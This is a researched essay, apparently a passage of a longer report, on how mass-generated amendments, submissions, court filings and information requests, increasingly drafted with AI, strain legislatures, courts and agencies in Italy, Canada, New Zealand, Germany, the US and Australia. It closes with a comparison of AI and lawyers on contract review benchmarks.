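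Challengers first need to know that AI was involved. Student Defense, a legal group, suspected that the Education Department had used AI to review and answer comments, and in October 2025 it sued for records on the department's use of AI in rulemaking. A disclosure requirement would make such lawsuits unnecessary, but a label with only the words "used AI" would reveal little, because it would apply both to a lawyer who asked Gemini to shorten a paragraph and to an office that published Gemini's 20-minute draft almost unchanged.

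## Legislatures faced with generated amendments and submissions

Legislatures can deal with a large volume of text much more easily than US agencies can. A legislature can vote down an amendment without giving a reason, and it can often group amendments, rule them out or end the debate. An agency has to be more careful, because a court can strike down its rule for failing to answer one significant comment. However, the legislature's methods can also take amendments and speaking time from members who had no part in the mass submissions.

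### Italy's 82 million amendments

In September 2015, the Italian Senate was debating a constitutional reform that would have replaced it with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, a senator from the opposition Northern League, submitted 82,730,460 amendments, according to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015).

Calderoli used software to generate amendments years before LLMs were available. Blitz Quotidiano's *Calderoli Palazzo Madama cyberguerra all'ultimo* describes three algorithms that took an amendment and produced variants, for example by moving a comma or swapping in synonyms. Calderoli gave the example of the software replacing "pear" with "fruit" and then with "vegetable".

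Calderoli spent almost nothing on producing the variants, but handling them could have been very expensive. For an earlier batch of 513,449 amendments, Blitz Quotidiano calculated that one printed copy would fill 100 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and that copies for all 321 senators would cost €930,900 (*Emendamenti Calderoli stampati peserebbero 802.900 kg e costerebbero 1 mln di euro*). At the same rate, printing 82.7 million amendments for every senator would have cost about €150 million.

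The League filed electronically, and Senate staff numbered and sorted all the amendments. But the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, still had to decide whether each one was admissible. He told senators that at one minute each, 85 million amendments would take him 17 years. Calderoli replied that it would take 161 years, working 24 hours a day (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2015). Calderoli's arithmetic was right, and a full-time employee would need about 810 years.

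On September 29, Grasso refused to receive the amendments that the League had not already filed in committee. He relied on his power to decide what the Senate may consider, and on a timetable that required a final vote by October 13. He did not call the amendments inadmissible, because that would have meant judging content he had not examined.

| Stage | Amendments left | Time to read them at one minute each, without a break |
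|---|---|---|
| Calderoli's submission | 82.7 million | 157 years |
| After the League withdrew those on Articles 1 and 2 | about 72 million | 137 years |
| After Grasso's ruling | 383,500 | 266 days |
| Article 1 only, after a second ruling the next day | about 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The Senate passed the reform on October 13 by 178 votes to 17, after most opposition parties had left the chamber, according to DW's *Italy's Senate votes to relinquish power* (2015). Calderoli's amendments therefore did not delay the vote beyond the deadline. Italian voters rejected the reform in a referendum the following year.

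Calderoli may have meant the amendments mainly as a bargaining tool rather than a way to cause delay. Luigi Zanda, who led the governing Democratic Party's senators, said that Calderoli had publicly described them as a way to win approval for parts of the reform he cared about. That kind of bargaining works only if the majority can't easily get rid of the amendments.

### What other senators lost

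Vito Crimi of the Five Star Movement, which had filed just 117 amendments, objected that by Grasso's reasoning, a future president could give the Senate only a few hours and then reject 100 amendments because there was no time to read them. Grasso answered that the difference between 117 and 85 million was obvious. He was right about this case, but he didn't say when a lack of time would justify rejecting amendments.

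Renato Schifani, who supported the ruling, asked whether Grasso could readmit any amendment that contained a new idea. Grasso replied that he would have to read all of them to find one. So nobody knows whether the ruling discarded any sound amendments, although the League could have pointed them out.

Schifani then suggested that the League name the seven to ten points it considered essential. Grasso noted that the lower house already had a similar rule, under which each party picks its most important amendments, in proportion to its size. If ten parties each chose ten amendments and the Senate debated every one for ten minutes, it would need about 17 hours. Such a rule protects minority parties much better than refusing everything, but it does little for a senator who disagrees with their own party.

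Zanda wanted to require a handwritten signature on every amendment. At two seconds per signature, Calderoli would have needed about 40,000 hours to sign 72 million amendments, while a senator with 117 would need about four minutes. Calderoli objected that certified electronic signatures are valid throughout the public administration. He was right, but software can't remove the work of signing by hand.

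The next day the majority used another procedure against a much smaller number of amendments. Grasso ruled out most of the amendments to Article 1 because the lower house had changed only one paragraph of the article. According to one League senator, about 200 were left. Grasso gave senators an hour's break to study them, which allowed about 18 seconds per amendment.

Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato scontro sul canguro che cancella 19 voti segreti* counted 19 secret votes due on the remaining amendments, in which members of the majority could defect without anyone knowing. But Roberto Cociancich, a Democratic Party senator, had filed an amendment that rewrote the disputed paragraph and would make the other amendments fall automatically if it passed. Italians call this a "kangaroo" because it jumps over the rest. The Senate passed it and approved Article 1, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Riforma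 Senato passa l'emendamento canguro seduta sospesa*.

Calderoli called this a fraud. According to the record of Senato della Repubblica, he said the opposition had been watching a nearly identical amendment signed by the majority's leaders, which he considered a decoy. He had asked for time to propose changes to that amendment, but Grasso refused because the debate on Article 1 had already begun. Opposition senators said they had received the text only about an hour earlier. The League's flood of amendments can't justify any of this, since Grasso had already removed nearly all of them by then.

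### Canada's 19,600 amendments

Canada's 18-page Bill C-50 required the government to plan how to help energy workers move into new jobs as the economy shifts away from fossil fuels. In late 2023 the opposition Conservatives proposed 19,600 amendments to it in committee, almost 1,100 per page, according to CTV News' *Liberals accuse Conservatives of using AI for amendments to jobs bill*.

A member of the Bloc Québécois, another opposition party, asked in the House of Commons how anyone could produce so many amendments so quickly, and whether the Conservatives had used AI (openparliament.ca (2023)). The following April, Steven MacKinnon, the Liberal government's House leader, called them "robo-amendments created by AI" and said the Conservatives had admitted it. Shannon Stubbs, the Conservatives' critic on the bill, had told a committee in March that the amendments "were not generated by AI".

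The number of amendments alone doesn't show whether an LLM wrote them. At two minutes per amendment, ten people could have written 19,600 in about 65 hours each. A simple program like Calderoli's could have generated them in seconds without an LLM. The later amendments published by the House of Commons of Canada include small variations on the same lines. One shortens a passage in the preamble to "fostering the creation of sustainable jobs", and the next keeps those words but adds a forecast of 170,000 immediate job losses. A person, a template or an LLM could have produced either.

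On December 4, 2023, the House passed an order limiting the committee's debate on the bill to two hours, from 6:30 to 8:30 p.m. The chair explained at the start of the meeting that he then had to put everything left to a vote without further discussion (openparliament.ca). Two hours would have allowed about a third of a second for each of the 19,600 amendments. Voting on them all at one minute each would have taken nearly 14 days without a break. The government blamed Conservative obstruction for the time limit, and the Conservatives called the limit undemocratic.

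When the bill returned to the full House, it faced 207 amendments. A recorded vote takes about 15 minutes, so voting on each amendment separately would have taken 52 hours. Speaker Greg Fergus grouped them into no more than 64 votes, which reduced the maximum to 16 hours. He cited earlier Speakers' rulings, including some by Andrew Scheer, who was by then the Conservative House leader.

The bill had been stalled for about four months by then. The Liberals had taken it off the agenda in December, days after the Conservatives forced 30 hours of continuous voting on government spending, to avoid a repeat. They chose to wait, so the amendments account for only part of the delay. Still, about 200 amendments that could each require a vote seem to have caused the Canadian government more trouble than 82 million caused the Italian one. Legislatures are more vulnerable to the number of separate votes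 they must hold than to the amount of text they receive.

### New Zealand's public submissions

New Zealand's Parliament invites the public to send written comments on bills. A select committee, a small group of members, receives these submissions, hears some submitters in person and recommends whether the bill should proceed. In 2025, two bills championed by David Seymour, the leader of the small ACT party, drew very large numbers of submissions.

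New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill would have defined in law the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The select committee considering the bill received more than 307,000 submissions, of which about 8 percent supported it, according to The Spinoff's *Select committee recommends scrapping Treaty principles bill amid huge opposition* (2025). Roughly half of the online submissions arrived on the last day before the original deadline, Smith reported for RNZ, the public broadcaster. Technical problems prevented some people from submitting, so the committee reopened submissions for several days.

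At four minutes each, 307,000 submissions would take about 20,500 hours to read, or nearly 12 staff-years. The committee reported less than 12 weeks after submissions closed, so reading them all by then would have required more than 50 people working full time. It finished about 40 days before its deadline even though many submissions were still unprocessed. Duncan Webb, a Labour member, proposed asking for more time, but the committee rejected this. Thousands of submissions were not part of the official record when the committee reported, according to Chris Lynch Media's *Select committee recommends Treaty Principles Bill not proceed following overwhelming public opposition* (2025). A US agency could not safely finish with thousands of submissions missing from its record.

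Spoken submissions were even harder to fit in. About 16,000 people asked to speak, according to Dexter's *Committee calls for Treaty bill to be scrapped*. The committee heard 529 in 79 hours, or nine minutes each. Hearing everyone at that pace would have taken about 300 eight-hour days.

The unprocessed submissions almost certainly didn't affect the outcome, because ACT's two coalition partners had already committed to voting against the bill. The committee recommended dropping it, and Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11, according to the Ministry of Justice's *A Treaty Principles Bill*.

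The Regulatory Standards Bill, which sets out principles for making laws and regulations, had even less public support but did better. Te Ao Māori News' *Select committee backs contentious Regulatory Standards Bill despite overwhelming opposition* (2025) reported that 98.7 percent of 159,000 submissions opposed the bill and fewer than 1 percent supported it. The committee still recommended that it proceed, and agreements among the governing parties evidently mattered more than the number of submissions for and against.

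Submissions on that bill closed on June 23. On July 8, officials sent Seymour initial advice in the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), based on their analysis so far. Reading all 159,000 submissions in those 15 days would have taken nearly 150 people, so the advice must have relied on a fraction of them or on software to do much of the reading. The committee's final totals classify every submission as supporting, opposing or neither, but they don't show whether anyone noticed an unusual argument or a drafting error.

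### The claim about bots

Before the Regulatory Standards Bill reached Parliament, the ministry published a discussion document about it and received about 23,000 responses. The ministry found that 88 percent opposed the proposal and 0.33 percent supported it at least partly. Seymour claimed that "bots" had created 99.5 percent of the responses, according to RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025).

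He gave no evidence, and his number is hard to reconcile with the ministry's. If bots had written 99.5 percent of the responses, only about 115 would have been genuine. Only 88 percent of responses opposed the proposal, so even if all of those were fake, bots would also have had to write about 2,600 that did not oppose it. A campaign against the proposal would have had little reason to do that.

RNZ (2025) explained that activists had given people online tools for making submissions. Tania Waikato, a lawyer who campaigned against the bill, said her side had pushed hard in the last five days before the deadline. She called Seymour's claim about bots an insult to people who had given up part of their summer holidays (Te Ao Māori News' *Tania Waikato calls Seymours ‘bots’ claim to be a ‘huge insult’* (2025)). Such a campaign can produce a late surge of similar submissions, just as a bot can.

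David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, said Parliament's cybersecurity team had not reported any bots making submissions, according to Omny.fm's *Dr David Wilson* (2025). That is reassuring about Parliament, but the disputed responses went to the ministry. Officials could have tested Seymour's claim by contacting a random sample of the people named on those responses.

### Clauses that nobody notices

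A small, well-placed change to a law can have more effect than millions of amendments. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (Schneier on Security, first published in 2023), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier worry about "microlegislation", small changes to a law that serve a particular interest without making it obvious who benefits. They expect AI to make such changes easier to find and write.

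To become law, a hidden clause has to be in a text that the majority intends to pass, because the majority will vote down or discard a flood of opposition amendments as a batch. Cociancich's amendment, which Calderoli says the opposition overlooked, shows how well this can work even without AI.

Sanders and Schneier's main evidence comes from political scientist Amy McKay's study of lobbying and amendments in a US Senate committee. She found that amendments were more likely to pass when the groups behind them had given money to particular senators on the committee. Sanders and Schneier also take her work as proof that computer models can predict which amendments will succeed. Her work is good evidence that small changes are worth paying for, but it doesn't show that legislators failed to notice them or that AI has made them more common.

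*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023), an early experiment with AI lobbying, used an OpenAI model to judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and then draft letters asking the sponsors for changes. This approach is less secretive because a sponsor who receives such a letter knows who wants the change. Current models are far better at both tasks and could also suggest the exact words to insert.

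Legislators have already passed a law without knowing that AI wrote it. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, mention an AI-written law passed by a Brazilian municipality in 2023. The city council, in Porto Alegre, learned only after the vote that a member had used ChatGPT to draft it. But the councillors knew what the law did, which was to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters.

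In 2025 a US House committee added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a huge budget bill at the last minute. Critics spotted it within days, according to ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea”*, and the Senate later removed it by 99 votes to 1. The quick detection is mildly encouraging, but a ban affecting every state is easy to notice. An exemption that helps one company might escape attention for years, so the known cases probably make detection look more reliable than it is.

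Legislators can use AI to look for such clauses. For a few dollars, a model could read a 1,000-page bill and list every change to existing law. Someone would still have to work out who benefits from each change. If a majority introduces its text an hour before the vote, there may not be time to do that, even with a perfect list.

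## Courts, complaints and information requests

Courts, complaint offices and the officials who handle requests for government records usually have to decide each filing separately, even when many make the same argument, because each person wants a decision about their own benefits, debts or documents. By contrast, a legislature can vote down thousands of amendments together, and a US agency writing a rule can answer a point once however many people raise it. Near-duplicate detection therefore saves courts and these offices much less work than it saves a rulemaking agency.

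### Flooding and its two forms

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define flooding as when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search. Flooding is quantitative when there are more requests and qualitative when each request takes more work.

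When the number of filings and the time each one takes both rise, the effects multiply. If a court's load is 0.8 and both rise by half, the load becomes 1.8. A cap on the number of filings would not limit their length.

People file when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Schmitz and colleagues think the services most at risk are those that offer large benefits but are hard to apply to, such as courts and tax offices, because the difficulty has kept demand down. Making contact easier raised demand before LLMs too. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent.

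### Eighty-four suspected cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for flooding in 12 countries, covering the same 13 areas of government in each. Gemini models with web access named 2,288 candidate services and gathered evidence on most of them. The lead author then reviewed the models' recommendations. A service had to meet three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make filing cheaper in some specific way.
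- Demand had changed in a way that fit this explanation.
- The government body itself, or a reputable outside source, had attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three. Nineteen involved courts and legal services, ten involved regulatory complaints and nine involved benefits.

In 87 percent of the cases, people used LLMs to generate legally sophisticated text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. Filings became more complex in 90 percent of cases and more numerous in 60 percent, with both changes in half. Most filers appeared to act in good faith, though in Brazil some people claimed disability benefits with fake medical certificates written by AI. The researchers found overworked staff and calls for bigger budgets but judged the strain moderate so far.

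The researchers warn that their data support no causal or quantitative claims about AI's role. Eighty-four out of 2,288 is not a rate of flooding, because the study leaves out any flooded service whose problems nobody publicly blamed on AI. Only 25 cases have figures on volume over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released. The 90 percent figure may also be too high, because officials are more likely to notice AI where it makes filings longer. They can recognize a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with short boxes.

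Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials in different countries to have blamed AI independently and wrongly. But officials could make the same mistake because they read the same news, and AI is a convenient explanation for an agency that wants more staff or higher fees. The 84 cases are most useful as a list of places to investigate.

### German social courts

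Germany's social courts decide disputes over benefits, pensions, health insurance and disability. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. An ordinary lawsuit can take well over a year, so people who can't wait may apply for an urgent order, which usually takes a month or two.

Urgent applications to social courts in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia rose by 55 percent in 2025, according to *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a press release from the judges' association Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung. Schmitz and colleagues describe this as a rise in caseload, which they report some social courts largely attribute to AI. Ordinary lawsuits in the state rose by 9.3 percent to 66,308, still far below the 89,384 filed in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

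Other figures show the same contrast. *Pressebericht 2025* (Sozialgericht Duisburg, 2026) gives figures for one large court in the state. *Sozialgerichte* (Walsroder Zeitung, 2026) cites a national survey by a judges' journal. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from welfare groups and a lawyers' association on cases against job centers, which pay basic income support.

| Change from a year earlier | Ordinary lawsuits | Urgent applications |
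|---|---|---|
| Duisburg, 2025 | +10% | +53% |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | +9% | +55% |
| Germany, 2025 | +10% | +47% |
| Cases against job centers, January to July 2026 | +19% | +125% |

Urgent applications are still a small part of the total. Duisburg received 1,080 of them in 2025, along with 9,770 lawsuits, and its total caseload grew by 13 percent. The court also lost judges, and new cases per full-time judge rose from 306 to 369. If a judge works 1,750 hours a year, the time available per case fell from 5.7 hours to 4.7. Saxony's courts have received complaints of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). At a minute per page, reading 300 pages takes five hours.

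Lawsuits that the Duisburg court finished in 2025 took an average of 13.65 months, down from 14.8. This is only mildly reassuring, because the court finished 8 percent fewer cases than the year before and its backlog grew by 4.4 percent.

### Whether AI caused the German surge

The Duisburg court thinks AI largely explains its jump in urgent applications, which came mostly in the second half of 2025. Many applicants had no lawyer and submitted long texts in which judges regularly found citations to nonexistent rulings. The judges' association adds that chatbots sometimes advise people to seek an urgent order before they have even applied to the job center for benefits. This mistake could lead to more urgent cases without many more ordinary lawsuits, which fits the table.

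However, nobody has counted the AI-written filings. Filers rarely label them, so judges have to estimate how many there are, as Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) acknowledges. There are other explanations too. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report on the social courts in the state of Hesse, also mentions the rising cost of living and changes to benefits. Sell quotes a campaigner who says job centers have become much harsher. A family that suddenly loses its income has good reason to seek an urgent order.

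Basic income cases in Hesse's courts rose by 42 percent in 2025 to 4,927, but this was still fewer than the 6,793 they received in 2016, long before chatbots could write complaints. The filings in 2016 were probably shorter, though.

The increase continued in 2026. Hesse's courts received 46 percent more cases in the first quarter than a year earlier, and 23 percent were urgent, up from an average of 15 percent in 2025. *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (n-tv, 2026) reported in September that urgent cases at a court in northern Germany had more than doubled in a year. The president of Germany's highest social court warned in an interview that the surge could block the justice system (Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, 2026).

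### One man's 182,268 pages

A single person can also overwhelm a court. Between October 2025 and June 2026, one man sent Berlin's social court 2,841 messages with 26,456 attachments through a government mailbox for digital filings, according to beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026). Together they came to 182,268 pages, and many concerned cases at other courts. Reading them at one minute per page would take about 3,000 hours, or 1.7 staff-years. It is unclear from the report whether he used AI.

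The court's president announced that it would no longer read or forward these abusive messages. The man sued, and in October 2026 Berlin's administrative court ruled against him, reasoning that he still had effective access to the courts because he could write to them by post. If printing cost five cents per page, printing everything he had sent would cost about €9,100 before postage.

This remedy works well because it restores the effort of filing for one person and leaves the digital mailbox open to everyone else. But it would not reduce the workload if a thousand people each filed one long application.

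### Self-represented litigants in US federal courts

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and organized mass litigation. People without a lawyer filed roughly 11 percent of these cases for about two decades, and 16.8 percent in fiscal 2025. That year's 41,490 self-represented filings were nearly double the average before AI, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

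Each case also generates more work. Shah and Levy matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record every motion, response and order. To compare recent cases fairly with older ones, they counted only the entries from each self-represented case's first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, the total per court was 158 percent above its average before AI. Opposing parties also have to read and answer many of these filings.

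To look for AI-generated text directly, the researchers ran a detector on 1,600 randomly chosen complaints. It flagged only one of the 800 from before ChatGPT, so false alarms appear rare. It flagged 1 percent of complaints from 2023 and 18 percent from early 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 3.5 percent for 2024 and 10.5 percent for 2025. Because the sample has about 200 complaints per year, the 2026 figure has a 95 percent range of roughly 13 to 24 percent.

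These results show that people use AI to write complaints, but not that AI caused the rise in filings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove causation. Shah and Levy agree that they haven't identified a causal effect, though they find the trend hard to explain without AI. Economic hardship is another possible cause. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13 percent from 2007 to 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. The recent rise is much larger, so hardship alone seems unlikely to explain it.

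The increase is concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where the main task is to write a clear account of what happened. Patent and securities cases, which require sustained expertise, have not increased. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the increase, but a weak economy would also produce more disputes over debts and foreclosures.

A second study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), estimates that 13.9 percent of complaints written since AI became available, excluding those on standard forms, show signs of AI drafting. If that rate held for all 41,490 filings in 2025, roughly 5,800 would show such signs. Filings rose by roughly 20,000 over the earlier average, so visible AI drafting could explain less than a third of the increase, even if none of those filers would have sued without it. The rest must come from AI use that leaves no trace in the text, such as legal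 research or translation, or from other causes.

### Citations to cases that don't exist

LLMs sometimes invent court rulings, so someone has to check that the cited cases exist. If a chatbot writes a brief with 20 citations in under a minute and each takes ten minutes to check, the judge's staff spend more than three hours checking them, and the opposing lawyer spends another three at a client's expense. Checking takes longer when a case is real but doesn't support the argument, because someone has to read the ruling.

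By April 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 court sanctions worldwide for AI errors, about 800 of them in the United States. Austria's Supreme Court rejected the first AI-generated appeal it received for its invented citations and poor argument, according to KNOETZL's *Austrian Supreme Court Gives AI-generated Appeal Short Shrift* (2026).

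Sanctions may make lawyers more careful, since lawyers have licenses and reputations to lose. Sanctions work less well on people who represent themselves and believe what a chatbot told them. In Hesse, judges who ask such claimants for missing information often get another long AI-written text with new false citations. The Hessisches Landessozialgericht says these claimants trust the chatbot's legal assessment more than the court's.

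Software can check whether a cited case exists, as Hesse's court president proposes. The check could run at filing, so that the filer has to correct any false citation before a judge or opponent sees it. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder to automate.

### Information requests in Australia

Freedom of information laws let anyone ask the government for its records. A request can be one sentence long, but officials may have to search several systems and remove private details before they answer. If a request takes a minute to generate and six hours to answer, one person can create a year's work for an official in about five hours.

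The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians called its changes to the law undemocratic. Schmitz and colleagues classify the Australian case as an increase in the number of requests, not their complexity. At one point they list reintroduced fees among the responses that appear effective, but elsewhere they say only that Australia considered them. They didn't measure the success of any response, so the case is not evidence that fees work.

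Fees are a particular problem for information requests because journalists and watchdog groups may need to file many of them. A fee that barely affects a company looking for commercial information could stop a local newspaper from investigating.

### Valid claims that people couldn't write before

Many of the new filers have good cases. Sell reports that about one in three lawsuits against job centers completed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. People can also object directly to the job center before going to court, and officials' errors or omissions accounted for about half of the successful objections. If courts get busier because more people can challenge wrong decisions, that extra work is part of the courts' job.

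In Hesse, judges decided just 22 percent of lawsuits in 2025, and claimants won at least partly in 16 percent of those. Many of the other lawsuits ended in a settlement or a concession by the agency.

Outcomes in US federal courts have changed little, although it is hard to tell whether the additional cases are weaker than the older ones. Courts dismissed about 60 percent of self-represented cases before AI and 63 percent afterward, while settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, according to eDiscovery Today. Fewer than 1 percent of these litigants won outright in either period. If those rates applied to every filing, settlements would have grown from about 4,200 a year to 9,500. Some defendants surely settle weak claims because fighting them costs more, but thousands more people are probably getting something from their cases.

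Germany also has a shortage of lawyers for these cases. It has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,314 in employment law, according to a Bundestag document. Hesse's court president blames the low flat fees for social court cases, and thinks the shortage is one reason claimants turn to AI. Chatbots can also help people who struggle with German explain their situation. But the judges' association warns that chatbots often don't tell people to register as unemployed, which is required for unemployment benefits.

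### Responses, and whom they shut out

Governments have responded explicitly to AI in 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly with narrow or nonbinding measures such as guidance on using AI. The table shows the main options.

| Response | Cases, out of 84 | How fast it works | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, caps, identity checks and other friction | 14 | Quickly, even during a surge | Poor people and those who struggle with technology |
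| Redesigned forms and procedures | 13, all small changes | Months for small changes, years for large ones | People whose problem doesn't fit the form |
| AI in processing | 21 | Fairly quickly for a single step | People whose unusual argument the software misses |

Governments can also make filing less worthwhile by cutting benefits, narrowing eligibility or fining people whose claims fail. This discourages claims no matter how good AI becomes, but it usually requires new legislation and can hurt people who never used AI.

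In November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", the newspaper taz reported. Hesse's court president argues that free access leaves people no reason to drop a hopeless case. He points out that other German courts charge fees and offer legal aid to those who can't pay. He says fees would also raise lawyers' pay in social cases, and that lawyers could shorten filings and talk clients out of weak claims.

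His point about lawyers is good, but a fee sorts people mainly by how much money they have. It may deter someone with a good case who can't afford it, but not someone with a weaker case whose chatbot has assured them that they will win. Suppose a fee deters 360 of 900 people who would have sued a job center, regardless of the strength of their claims. This spares the court about as many cases as one Duisburg judge handles in a year. If a third of those lawsuits would have succeeded at least in part, 120 people lose money they were owed, which hiring another judge would avoid.

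Legal aid would protect some claimants from court fees, but it would also take up some of the judges' time that the fees would save. In Germany, legal aid requires a case to have a reasonable prospect of success, so a judge has to look at the claim before deciding whether the claimant must pay. In the first quarter of 2026, 37 percent of new cases in Hesse concerned means-tested benefits, and most of those claimants would presumably qualify on income. US experience also suggests that fees don't stop a surge in filings. Self-represented filings nearly doubled in federal courts that charge $405, about twice the typical state court fee, though people who can't afford it can ask for a waiver.

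Caps on the number of filings are fairer when a few people cause most of the work. A page limit would help with long texts, and a court could let claimants exceed it if they explain why. Identity checks make caps enforceable. The checks deter fewer honest people here than in rulemaking, because someone who wants a benefit has to give their name anyway.

Better forms could reduce the work without turning people away. On a form for urgent applications, people could state which decision they are challenging, whether they have already applied to the job center, and what will happen if they have to wait. This would catch some of the chatbots' worst advice before a case reached a judge. The judges' association wants simple online access to the courts, with help for claimants. Frankfurt's social court is already testing video appointments in which court staff write down a person's claim. The appointments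 take staff time, but probably less than finding the same facts in 40 pages of AI-written argument.

Courts can also use AI to shorten what they receive. Hesse's court president suggests using software to reduce long filings to the essential facts and check claimants' income and assets. As with public comments, a summary may leave out the one point that matters. But a court knows who wrote each filing, so it can send that person the summary and ask what is missing before a judge relies on it. This would work best in ordinary lawsuits, because in an urgent case waiting even a few days for a reply could leave someone without money for food.

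## Contracts drafted and reviewed by AI

Someone who receives a draft contract has more freedom than a judge or regulator who receives a filing, because they don't have to answer anything in it and can refuse to sign. But a signature generally binds a person even if they didn't read what they signed, a principle lawyers call the duty to read. A company that overlooks a bad liability clause is usually bound by it until the contract ends, whereas an agency that overlooks an important comment may get a chance to fix its rule.

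US courts can refuse to enforce terms that are unconscionable (grossly unfair) or that unfairly surprise a buyer, and several states prohibit particular terms in consumer contracts. These exceptions offer little help to a business that agreed to a merely unfavorable clause.

### Terms that went unread before AI

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* recounts that one company, PC Pitstop, offered a reward in its license to anyone who read that section and got in touch, and that four months passed before somebody claimed the $1,000.

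Legal scholars have long argued that this might not matter, because if enough buyers read the terms and shop around, a seller that can't tell them from other buyers has to offer everyone decent terms. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde developed this "informed minority" argument in 1979. In one of their examples, it worked for prices if a third of buyers were informed, but the share who opened a software license was less than a hundredth of that.

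In the working-paper version of their study, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a seller to offer one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. They found that a seller would do better to lose every customer who read the license than to offer the term. That would probably still be true if readers were ten times as common, and perhaps a hundred times. The study covers only software sold online, and a seller may still avoid harsh terms to protect its reputation, but the findings largely undermine the informed-minority argument in that market.

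Companies read their contracts with each other more carefully because more money is at stake and they can often negotiate. Much of the work on AI contract review focuses on these contracts.

### How AI review works

A company that signs many contracts often keeps a playbook, a list of the terms it wants on each subject and the compromises it will accept. A typical review tool splits a draft into clauses, identifies what each one covers and compares it with the playbook. The tool flags departures from the playbook and proposes edits, known as redlines, which a lawyer accepts or rejects before sending the draft back.

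Suppose the playbook requires 30 days' notice of a price increase. If the draft specifies ten days, the tool only has to change the number. But if the draft lets the supplier charge "its published rates", the tool has to detect that the supplier could raise those rates without notice.

Checking a contract against a company's playbook is easier than finding the significant comments in a docket, because the company has decided in advance what it cares about. But the check may miss a harmful clause on a subject the playbook doesn't cover.

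### Models against lawyers

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) was an early test that used ten procurement contracts and a playbook. Several larger comparisons followed. In February 2025, Vals AI compared commercial legal tools with lawyers who didn't know they were part of a benchmark. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported on LegalBenchmarks.ai's test of 13 AI tools. Leong's *Independent benchmark study*, published on the software company Ivo's blog, described how Ivo had three attorneys score marked-up contracts without knowing who or what had produced them.

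| Test | Sample | Lawyers | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing contract terms (Vals AI) | 20 questions | 79.7% | 53.6% and 65.0% |
| Answering questions about documents (Vals AI) | 30 questions | 70.1% | 72.7% to 94.8% |
| Reliable first drafts (LawNext) | 30 tasks | 56.7% overall, 70% for the best | 73.3% for the best |
| Marking up whole contracts (Leong) | 19 contracts | 4.56 | 4.52 for Ivo, 3.50 for Claude for Word |

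The Vals AI results are nearly two years old, and the report lists two different scores for the better editing tool, 65.0 percent in a table and 59.4 percent in the text. In the drafting test, the best AI tool beat the best lawyer by one task, 22 to 21. Lawyers averaged 12 minutes per draft, while the tools were almost instant, according to Decoder.ca's *Study Finds AI Surpasses Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025).

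Ivo's lawyer needed ten hours for the 19 contracts, or about 32 minutes each, compared with 2 minutes and 45 seconds for the software. But the company was testing its own product against one lawyer, so a tie may reflect that lawyer's ability as much as the tool's. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) gives the scores as out of ten, but they would all be low on that scale, and a five-point scale would fit better with Ivo's praise for the lawyer.

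Vendors ran several of the available tests, and independent evidence is scarce. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists about the performance of widely marketed legal AI tools.

AI systems score lower on harder tests of contract work. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) collected results up to October 2026 in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. The best model scored 58 percent on ContractBench, a test of contract review, and 50 percent on RedlineBench, which simulates several rounds of negotiation over a software contract. All three researchers work for micro1, which helped produce both tests. On a separate benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, the leading system met every requirement on about 7 percent of tasks in May and 25 percent in October.

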